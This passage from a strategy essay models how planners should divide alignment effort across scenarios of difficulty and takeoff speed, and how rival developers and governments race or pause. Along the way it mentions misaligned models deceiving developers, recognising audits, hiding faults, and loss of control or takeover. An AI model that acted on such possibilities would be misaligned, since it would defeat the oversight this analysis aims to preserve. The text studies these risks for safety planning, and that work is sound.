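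## Which scenarios deserve the most effort

Staff, money and political attention are limited, so planners have to choose which possible worlds to prepare for. The most likely world is not always the best choice, because developers may keep control of AI there without extra help, or lose it whatever anyone does. According to the leverage argument, planners should concentrate on worlds where their effort can change the outcome.

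In the invented example, a 12-month delay rescues the company in only two of the nine combinations of difficulty and speed: middle difficulty with the fastest takeoff (0.12) and hard alignment with the slowest takeoff (0.09). Other actions would rescue it in other combinations.

| Action, if it works | Combinations rescued (months of work needed, months left) | Gain in the chance of success |
|---|---|---|
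| A 12-month delay | 12 and 6; 60 and 48 | 0.21 |
| Better tools that cut 12 months of work to 6 | 12 and 6 | 0.12 |
| A new method that cuts 60 months of work to 15 | 60 and 18; 60 and 48 | 0.21 |
| A 54-month stop, used only if the work needs 60 months | 60 and 6; 60 and 18; 60 and 48 | 0.30 |

An action may also fail, so the planner has to multiply the probability of each case by how much the action raises the chance of success there:

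gain = Σ P(case) × change in the chance of success in that case

If researchers have a one in five chance of finding the new method, trying to find it is worth 0.2 × 0.21 = 0.042.

Ranking actions one at a time can be misleading. The company would be certain to succeed with both the delay and the new method, because together they are enough even when the work needs 60 months and takeoff leaves 6. Neither is enough by itself in that case.

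### When difficulty could be almost anything

To use the leverage argument, a planner needs to know how much an extra unit of work raises the chance of success. Cotton-Barratt proposed a way to estimate this in *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, a 2014 essay about problems such as nuclear fusion, where nobody knows even roughly how much work a solution will take. He assumes that a problem has a threshold: spending less than that achieves nothing, and reaching it solves the problem completely. The threshold is equally likely to fall within each doubling of effort between a lower limit *x* and an upper limit *y*. The chance of solving the problem by the time people have spent *z* is then:

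ln(*z*/*x*) / ln(*y*/*x*)

Suppose alignment needs somewhere between 10 and 100,000 researcher-years, and each doubling of effort in that range is equally likely to solve it. The range contains about 13.3 doublings, so each has a 7.5 percent chance of success. Going from 10 researcher-years to 20 is as likely to solve the problem as going from 50,000 to 100,000. The chance that one more researcher-year will solve it is therefore inversely proportional to the effort already spent.

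Failure so far changes the estimate, because it rules out the lower thresholds.

| Researcher-years spent | Chance that the next one solves the problem, judged before any work | The same chance after all the work so far has failed | Chance that the next doubling solves it, after that failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.11 percent | 0.14 percent | 10 percent |
| 1,000 | 0.011 percent | 0.022 percent | 15 percent |
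| 10,000 | 0.0011 percent | 0.0043 percent | 30 percent |

The last column rises only because 100,000 researcher-years are always enough in the model. Suppose the planner instead starts with a 20 percent probability that alignment is impossible. If 10,000 researcher-years produce no solution, that probability rises to 50 percent, and the chance that doubling the total effort will produce one is 15 percent instead of 30.

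Cotton-Barratt meant the rule for cases of real ignorance, where a planner would put no more than about 30 percent of the probability between any amount of work and ten times that amount. The example meets this condition because it puts 25 percent in each tenfold range. Its 7.5 percent per doubling is also close to the 10 percent baseline in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, but that baseline is an assumption too, so the agreement is not independent evidence.

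The rule would be wrong for the two cases used earlier to compare measures of difficulty. In the case where developers know that training needs 60,000 person-years of rating, the first 50,000 have no chance of finishing the job. In the case where nobody can verify the fix, planners can't learn from failure, because Cotton-Barratt requires that they would have recognised success.

One advantage of the rule is that the upper limit matters less than one might expect. If 1,000 researcher-years have failed, raising the limit from 100,000 to a million lowers the value of the next researcher-year by only a third. In a follow-up essay, Cotton-Barratt concludes that a rough guess about difficulty is often good enough, because the calculation uses the logarithm of difficulty. By contrast, the value of extra work is proportional to the benefit of a solution and inversely proportional to the work already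 done.

He also points out that extra research often just brings a solution forward. For fusion, that would mean cheap power a little sooner. For alignment, it could determine whether developers have a solution by the time they need it. Suppose other people will do 5,000 researcher-years of work before that date and a new programme would add 500. Under the rule, the programme raises the chance of solving alignment in time by about one percentage point. A planner whose best guess is that alignment takes 5,200 researcher-years would think success depended entirely on the programme, while one whose best guess is 20,000 would think the programme useless.

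### Spreading effort across levels of difficulty

Anthropic proposed in 2023 to spread its research across its three scenarios for alignment difficulty. It expected safety research to matter most in the intermediate scenario. In the pessimistic one, it would gather evidence that safety techniques cannot prevent a catastrophe, and warn governments and other institutions. In the optimistic one, its alignment work would make AI useful sooner, and it might turn to helping policymakers with other risks. Some of the research would be valuable in all three scenarios. For example, better methods for measuring safety could confirm that a system is safe or provide convincing evidence that it is not.

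Cotton-Barratt's rule supports such a portfolio because effort has diminishing returns. Suppose alignment has a 0.3 probability of being easy, 0.4 of being of middle difficulty and 0.3 of being hard. Suppose also that work aimed at one case is useless in the others, and that each doubling of effort helps equally in the case it is meant for. The value of an extra researcher-year on a case is then proportional to that case's probability divided by the work already aimed at it. The best split makes these values equal, so total effort should be in the ratio 3:4:3.

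A funder also has to account for the work others are already doing. Suppose they have put 600 researcher-years into the easy case, 300 into the middle case and 100 into the hard one. A funder with 500 more should add none to the easy case, 214 to the middle and 286 to the hard one. The hard case is less likely than the middle case, but it gets more of the new work because it has received so little. If a doubling of effort helps only a third as much when alignment is hard, the best split changes to 420 for the middle case and 80 for the hard one. The best split therefore depends on how much research can help when alignment is hard, and the evidence on that is poor.

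According to *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty*, Olah similarly suggested promoting any method that would reduce the risk in some scenarios and that nobody would otherwise work on. Researchers would gradually learn to solve harder problems, and how quickly their progress slowed might show how hard alignment is. But the harder problems may have little to do with the easier ones. For example, training a chatbot to be polite would reveal little about whether a much more capable system would deceive its developers.

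### Concentrating on middle or hard worlds

*Different senses of alignment by default* uses the leverage argument to justify focusing on middle difficulty. It distinguishes worlds where ordinary commercial and social pressures are enough to produce aligned AI, worlds where alignment also needs a special but realistic effort, and worlds where the only hope is to restrict AI development drastically. The author gives the middle group a probability of a little under 50 percent but still puts it first, because extra work is mostly unnecessary if alignment happens anyway, and a worldwide restriction would be very hard to negotiate and enforce.

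*Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* starts from the same argument and recommends concentrating on harder worlds. Engineers usually build something, see what goes wrong and fix it. If that works for alignment, people will probably survive, so most of the danger is in worlds where it doesn't work. The post compares RLHF to paying software developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers may fix some errors, but they also learn to write programs that fail silently, and those failures don't get fixed because nobody sees them.

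The two posts disagree partly because they sort worlds differently. Planners have to set aside both the worlds that need no help, as *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* does, and the worlds that they cannot help. In the invented example, setting aside the first group leaves combinations with a total probability of 0.42, but a 12-month delay rescues the company in only half of them by probability. People who expect theory to solve problems that nobody can test will keep more of the hard worlds in the plan than people who think this is hopeless.

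*Creating worlds where iterative alignment succeeds* (2022) is more sceptical of theory. It points to humanity's poor record of solving problems without trial and error, which it attributes to mistakes building up in long chains of reasoning that nobody checks against the world. It proposes instead to make trial and error work in more worlds. This seems the most promising response to the disagreement, because engineers can make faults easier to see by leaving more time between models, planting faults to test their audits and avoiding training methods that hide misbehaviour. These measures might turn some hard worlds into middle ones, though they would not help against a fault that first appears in a system too powerful to contain.

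### Preparing for a fast takeoff

*Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work* argues that the people who already worry about AI would do most of the alignment research in a fast takeoff. If so, their work should matter more, hour for hour, in a fast takeoff than in a slow one.

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, worked out the size of a similar effect for the date when AI reaches roughly human level. He compared safety work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years with work aimed at the 50 years after that, using estimates from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. By their median estimates, early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival. Present work would be 1.5 times as relevant to it, and late arrival would leave time for ten times as much work in total. The value of work on early arrival, relative to late arrival,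 was therefore:

0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3

This calculation assumes that work done now does not affect how much other people do later. In a second model, research attracts more research, so 1 percent more work now leads to 1 percent more at every later date. Later scenarios also benefit from this growth, so the comparison no longer depends on the total amount of future work, but on how much work each scenario has already received. The researchers' median estimate was that late arrival had received three times as much, which gave a ratio of 0.22 × 3 = 0.66 and slightly favoured work on late arrival. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two models, and noted that replacing one person's estimates with another's could reverse the result.

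The same calculation applies to takeoff speed. Suppose researchers will have done 2,000 researcher-years of alignment work by the time they need a solution if takeoff is fast, and 20,000 if it is slow. With the earlier range of 10 to 100,000 researcher-years, another 100 would raise the chance of success by 0.53 percentage points in a fast takeoff and 0.054 in a slow one. A planner who thinks a fast takeoff is only a tenth as likely as a slow one could therefore still give the two about equal attention. If today's work attracts more work later, much of the advantage of focusing on a fast takeoff disappears.

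Unlikely scenarios are also unattractive to work on. Cotton-Barratt observes that someone who works for years on a possibility with a 1 percent chance will usually look afterwards as if they wasted their time. He thinks this leads people to neglect early scenarios, and the same could be true of fast takeoff.

The best scenario to plan for may depend on what a person can contribute. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, a rough research note, compares scenarios in which AI fully automates AI research in 2027, 2035 or 2045. It recommends that experienced researchers and policymakers who want to prevent an AI takeover plan for the earliest date, because there would be no time to train others. It recommends that funders plan for a date closer to 2035, since new organisations need time before they can spend large sums well. Later automation also makes a slow takeoff more likely, which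 could give funders a long time to pay for trustworthy AI researchers.

The note adds that preventing a takeover is worth more if the future that follows is better. It estimates that this future would be 30 to 50 percent more valuable for 2035 than for 2027. For people who think the two dates equally likely, focusing on 2027 therefore makes sense only if they could reduce the risk by at least that much more in that scenario. These percentages come from two people's guesses about matters such as the concentration of power, so they only weakly support choosing a particular year. The distinction between researchers and funders is more convincing, because it depends mainly on how long it takes to train people and build organisations.

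### Showing that alignment is hard

If alignment is too hard to solve in time, the most useful research may be the kind that persuades people to stop. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* suggests that thorough testing and interpretability work on leading systems could demonstrate the danger and build support for stopping.

Finding out that alignment is hard might be much easier than solving it. Researchers could turn the arguments for expecting deception, or a sudden failure of safety methods, into predictions about systems too weak to be dangerous, then try to produce those failures in the laboratory. A clear demonstration might also help rival companies and governments agree to stop, because each would know the others had seen the same evidence. But researchers will find nothing this way if the failures appear only in systems near or above human ability.

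In the invented example, only strong evidence would justify a 54-month stop over a 12-month delay. The stop is worth 0.325 in every case, while the delay is worth 0.85 if safety work needs 3 or 12 months and 0.15 if it needs 60, the hardest case. The stop is therefore better only if the probability of the hardest case is above 75 percent. That probability starts at 30 percent, so the evidence would have to be more than seven times as likely in the hardest case as in the others. If the company finds a fault in the audit that models cannot recognise, the probability rises only to 54 percent. A planner who gave more weight to humanity's long-term survival would give less weight to lost time, and would accept weaker evidence for the stop.

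### Where the leverage argument goes wrong

Planners may start to believe in the worlds they are planning for. Someone might reason that if alignment is hard, failure is certain, so everyone should act as if alignment were easy. This can be a sensible way to choose a strategy. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that takeoff is slow. A strategy that works half the time in a slow takeoff and never in a fast one has a 40 percent chance of success, far better than a strategy with a 5 percent chance at either speed. But if the first strategy also depends on three other convenient assumptions, each with an independent 50 percent chance of being true, its chance of success falls to 5 percent too.

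The habit can also distort beliefs in the other direction. In the invented example, there is a 30 percent chance that takeoff leaves only 6 months, but such fast takeoffs make up 57 percent (0.12/0.21) of the cases where a 12-month delay matters. A campaigner for delay would be right to think mostly about fast takeoff, but wrong to tell a government that takeoff will probably be fast, because the government needs the 30 percent figure for its other decisions.

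Another problem is that an action can help in one world and do harm in another. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* warns that strategies needed for success in an easy world could cause an existential catastrophe in a hard one. *Different senses of alignment by default* raises the opposite worry, that policies meant for a world where alignment is intractable may be counterproductive where it can be solved. Suppose a training method raises the chance of success by 10 percentage points if alignment is of middle difficulty, but lowers it by 15 if alignment is hard, because it hides faults. With the example's probabilities, the net effect is:

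0.4 × 0.10 − 0.3 × 0.15 = −0.005

A planner who looked only at the middle case would adopt the method and slightly reduce the overall chance of success. The formula in *Different senses of alignment by default* makes this mistake easy, because it multiplies the probability of one kind of world by the value and tractability of an action there. The planner has to add up the effects, including harmful ones, in every world. This favours research that is useful in many worlds and does little damage in the rest, such as better audits.

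Easy worlds may also deserve more effort than the leverage argument implies. Hubinger expects developers to succeed if alignment is only as hard as building a steam engine, but early steam engineers could learn from their failures. In 1769, Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered vehicle and is said to have driven it into a wall. It had no brakes, which earlier steam engines hadn't needed because they were stationary pumps. Engineers could add brakes after such a crash. An AI company might align one model, find that its methods fail on a much more capable successor, and lose control before it could make a repair as simple as adding brakes. The company might also know how to align the successor but skip the work to stay ahead of a competitor.

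Because of these possibilities, the easy cases in the invented example may not always end well. If haste or a missed repair caused disaster in a tenth of the cases where safety work needs only 3 months, the chance of success without delay would fall from 0.58 to 0.55. No advance in alignment theory would recover those three percentage points, but a company could recover some of them by retesting each model after changing it and withholding it until the known safety work is finished.

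## When developers or governments judge the unknowns differently

Several companies and at least two governments will decide whether to go ahead with more capable AI, each with its own estimate of how hard alignment is and how fast takeoff would be. Even if every estimate is reasonable, the outcome may depend on whoever is most optimistic.

### One optimist is enough

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group in which any member can take a step that affects everyone. All members want what is best for everyone, and their estimates of the step's value are right on average, but each estimate contains a random error. A harmful step still happens if one member overestimates its value by enough, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

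Suppose that training a stronger model would be bad by one standard deviation of each developer's error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a single developer wrongly thinks the step worthwhile with probability 0.16. The probability that at least one of *N* independent developers does so is:

1 − (1 − 0.16)^*N*

This is 0.29 for two developers and 0.58 for five.

A possible historical case is the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who realised in 1939 that splitting uranium could start an explosive chain reaction. At first he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he told colleagues and started Britain's atomic bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

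AI developers' errors are unlikely to be independent, because they read the same research and run similar tests. The table shows how correlation changes the example. The last column assumes that the five developers share their estimates and act on the average.

| Correlation between errors | One developer errs | At least one of five errs | The average of five is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.01 |
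| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

Correlated errors weaken the curse but also make sharing estimates less useful. If all five developers rely on an audit that misaligned models can recognise, they may all make the same mistake, and their agreement would be falsely reassuring. Independent tests are valuable only if developers share the results before anyone acts.

Sharing evidence may be impractical, and people can still disagree after seeing it. Developers can instead each require a higher estimated value before going ahead. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the best threshold for a case where the step's true value and the errors in estimating it both have a standard deviation of 1. The threshold is 0.54 for two people and 1 for four. With four people, raising the threshold from 0 to 1 reduces the chance that someone takes a step whose true value is −1 from 0.50 to 0.09.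 The chance that someone takes a step worth +1 falls only from nearly 1 to 0.94. This works only if everyone uses the higher threshold, and a company that gains from going ahead has a reason not to.

Another remedy is to let one person or institution decide for everyone. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse*, point out that even letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias towards action, though they prefer existing laws and institutions. In the example, a single decider would bring the chance of error back to 0.16.

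The curse also works in reverse when any member of a group can block a step. If five countries must all agree to a pause that is good by one standard deviation, there is a 0.58 probability that at least one wrongly refuses. An agreement that can start without unanimous consent avoids this, but the countries outside it may race ahead.

Critics doubt that the unilateralist's curse justifies much deference. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that the curse does not affect every group of agents. These are good reasons not to let a majority veto every unusual action, but they carry less weight when an action could cause an irreversible loss of control, because the historical record contains only actions that humanity survived.

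### Why one tax does not suit every developer

A government might try to restrain an optimistic developer with a tax equal to the harm it expects the developer to cause others. This works badly if the developer would also suffer from a catastrophe and disagrees with the government about how likely one is.

Suppose a catastrophe would cost the public 80 and the developer 20, and the government estimates its probability at 10 percent. The tax is then 0.10 × 80 = 8. The total expected loss is 10, so the government wants the developer to build a model only if the model would earn more than 10.

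| Developer's own probability of catastrophe | Expected profit after tax if the model earns 9 | If it earns 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| 10 percent | −1 | 1 |
| 30 percent | −5 | −3 |

The developer that agrees with the government makes the right choice in both cases. The optimist builds a model that the government thinks is too dangerous, and the pessimist gives up one that the government thinks is worth the risk. Correcting both choices would require the tax to be 10 − 20*q*, where *q* is the developer's own probability. But the government can't observe *q*, and a developer could reduce its tax by pretending to be more worried than it is.

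Making developers pay damages after a catastrophe is even less effective against optimists. The developer that puts the probability at 1 percent would expect to pay only 0.8, and the catastrophe might leave nobody alive to collect the damages.

A cap, such as the adaptive speed limit described earlier, restrains even optimists, but it relies on the government's estimate of the unknowns. A government may not have a single estimate. *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* observes that military planners, intelligence analysts, laboratory scientists and political leaders can work with different models of the same uncertainty.

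### Racing without disagreement

Developers may go too fast even if they agree about the danger. The preprint *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies competing for commercial leadership. A company that speeds up improves its chance of winning, but a catastrophe would destroy the other companies' stakes as well as its own. In the model, racing leads to an 18-month takeoff and a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, the same as in Gan's other scenarios. A common rule on research that maximised the companies' joint payoff would lengthen the takeoff to 69 months and reduce the chance of catastrophe to 4.1 percent.

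Gan set the strength of competition to make the companies race at the assumed speed, so the 18 months is not evidence of how fast they would really go. The more useful result is that when one company slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the safety benefit of a common rule. A cautious company therefore can't simply make up for its rivals' optimism by being more careful itself.

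### What rivals know about each other

Companies and governments may also be uncertain about how advanced their rivals are. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams whose skill at building AI varies at random between 0 and μ. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, and the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI doesn't cause a disaster. Enmity measures how much a team minds a rival's success, from 0 if it doesn't care who wins to 1 if losing is as bad as a disaster.

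The table gives the chance of disaster that their formulas imply for two teams.

| μ and enmity | Teams know nobody's skill | Teams know only their own | Teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 0 percent | 33 percent | 42 percent |
| 1 and 1 | 50 percent | 67 percent | 67 percent |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 50 percent | 78 percent | 67 percent |

In all three cases, the race is safest when teams know nothing about anyone's skill, because each team then expects only a modest gain from cutting safety. If both teams know that they are nearly level, a small cut could decide the race, so the leader has to take large risks to stay ahead. Extra teams can also make the race more dangerous. With μ at 2, enmity at 1 and no information, the chance of disaster would be 60 percent with five teams and zero with two.

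In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought real teams were close to complete ignorance because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Leading companies can now measure their own systems much better, so the second and third columns are probably more relevant.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that revealing rivals' capabilities can make a race more or less dangerous. States compete less when they discover they are far apart, but have more reason to sacrifice safety when they discover they are close. An intelligence agency that reports a rival's progress could therefore calm a race or intensify it. Races are usually more dangerous if a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning.

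### When rivals keep to a safe pace

Openness helps more if rivals can respond to what they learn. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the earlier model with a rising safety threshold, two firms can change their speed at any time. The threshold rises at speed *g*, a firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. Racing from the threshold carries a constant hazard λ, which determines which behaviour is stable, meaning that neither firm would gain by departing from it alone.

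| λ | Is racing stable? | Is pacing stable? |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Yes | No |
| Between the two limits | Yes | Yes |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | No | Yes |

If α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1. Between them, both firms would be better off pacing, but a firm that expects its rival to race will race too. Slower progress on safety makes pacing harder to sustain. If *g* falls to 0.25, the lower limit rises to 0.75, because staying at the threshold means giving up more growth. Hard alignment could therefore make firms less willing to slow down unless it also made racing look more dangerous.

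Pacing is also harder to sustain if a firm can see its rival's new capabilities only after a delay. In the example with *g* at 0.5, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard above the threshold, firms can sustain pacing with a delay of up to 0.61 units of time if λ is 0.9, but only 0.09 if λ is 0.6. Outside evaluators working within each company could shorten the delay.

The model gives both firms the same λ. If one firm believed λ was 0.4, it would prefer racing to permanent pacing whatever its rival did. The more optimistic firm would then decide the outcome, as in the unilateralist's curse, but it would be acting out of self-interest.

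### A pause between two countries

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), another preprint, studies two countries that agree to pause capability research for 36 months while continuing safety research. One country is six months behind and initially makes 81 percent of its progress by picking up the leader's ideas. If this country secretly breaks the agreement at the start, it needs 12 months to catch up, because it has less left to copy as the gap closes. The leader has to discover the breach and restart its own research within that time.

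As in Gan's other models, computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later begins with more computing power and closes the same gap faster. Catch-up time falls to 8.6 months if the programme starts one year into the pause, and to 5.7 months if it starts two years in, even though neither country's AI has visibly improved.

Gan assumes that each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats without an answer, and 1.0 if both race. If the other country detects the cheating in time, it restarts and both race. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of timely detection, *q*, is high enough that:

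3.2 × (1 − *q*) + 1.0 × *q* ≤ 2.5

This requires *q* to be at least 0.32. If inspectors would uncover a breach at a rate of *m* per month and the other country has *w* months to respond, then *q* is 1 − *e*^(−*mw*), so *mw* must be at least 0.383.

Monitoring costs each country 27*m*. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither will pay for a rate above 1.5/27, or 0.0556. The shortest workable response time is therefore:

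0.383 / 0.0556 = 6.9 months

Catch-up time falls below this after month 18.9, and the countries can no longer sustain the agreement voluntarily. If monitoring costs half as much, they need only about 3.4 months of catch-up time and can cooperate through month 31.8. At that point only 4.2 months of the pause remain, so the scheduled restart would come before a cheat could catch up, and the game no longer applies. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement cannot start.

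If the leader needs a month to restart its research, cooperation lasts only until month 14.8. If the countries also agree to match each other's safety research, it lasts until month 25.5. A follower with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, so an agreement with it would need cheaper monitoring from the start.

These dates don't forecast how long a treaty would last, because Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration. Gan also assumes that inspectors never raise false alarms, that the pause doesn't slow investment in chips, and that the follower always has 12 months to answer a breach by the leader. The model counts being overtaken during the pause as a strategic loss, even though in Gan's simulation a leader that waited until the scheduled restart would still be the first to reach AI that surpasses top experts. The case for a 36-month agreement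 is stronger if a temporary lead is not very useful.

The two governments' beliefs about danger matter too. Gan's payoffs assume a 10 percent chance of catastrophe if both countries pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both race. Changing only the last figure in his formulas gives these results:

| Chance of catastrophe that both governments expect from a race | How long the agreement can last |
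|---|---|
| 20 percent | It cannot start |
| 30 percent | Just under 6 months |
| 40 percent | 18.9 months |
| 50 percent | About 28 months |
| 60 percent | It cannot start |

Governments that worry too little gain too little from cooperation to pay for the monitoring. Up to a point, greater fear makes them willing to pay more. But above about 53 percent, a government that caught its rival cheating would rather stay paused than join a race, so its threat to restart would not deter cheating. In this example, one government at either extreme is enough to prevent the agreement.

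Using the risks from his takeoff scenario, in which racing from the start has an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, Gan finds that the countries can sustain cooperation only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Safety research during the first six months makes a race less dangerous, so the threat to race if the other side cheats becomes believable. Until then, the countries would need a response to cheating that did not require them to start a race they both feared.
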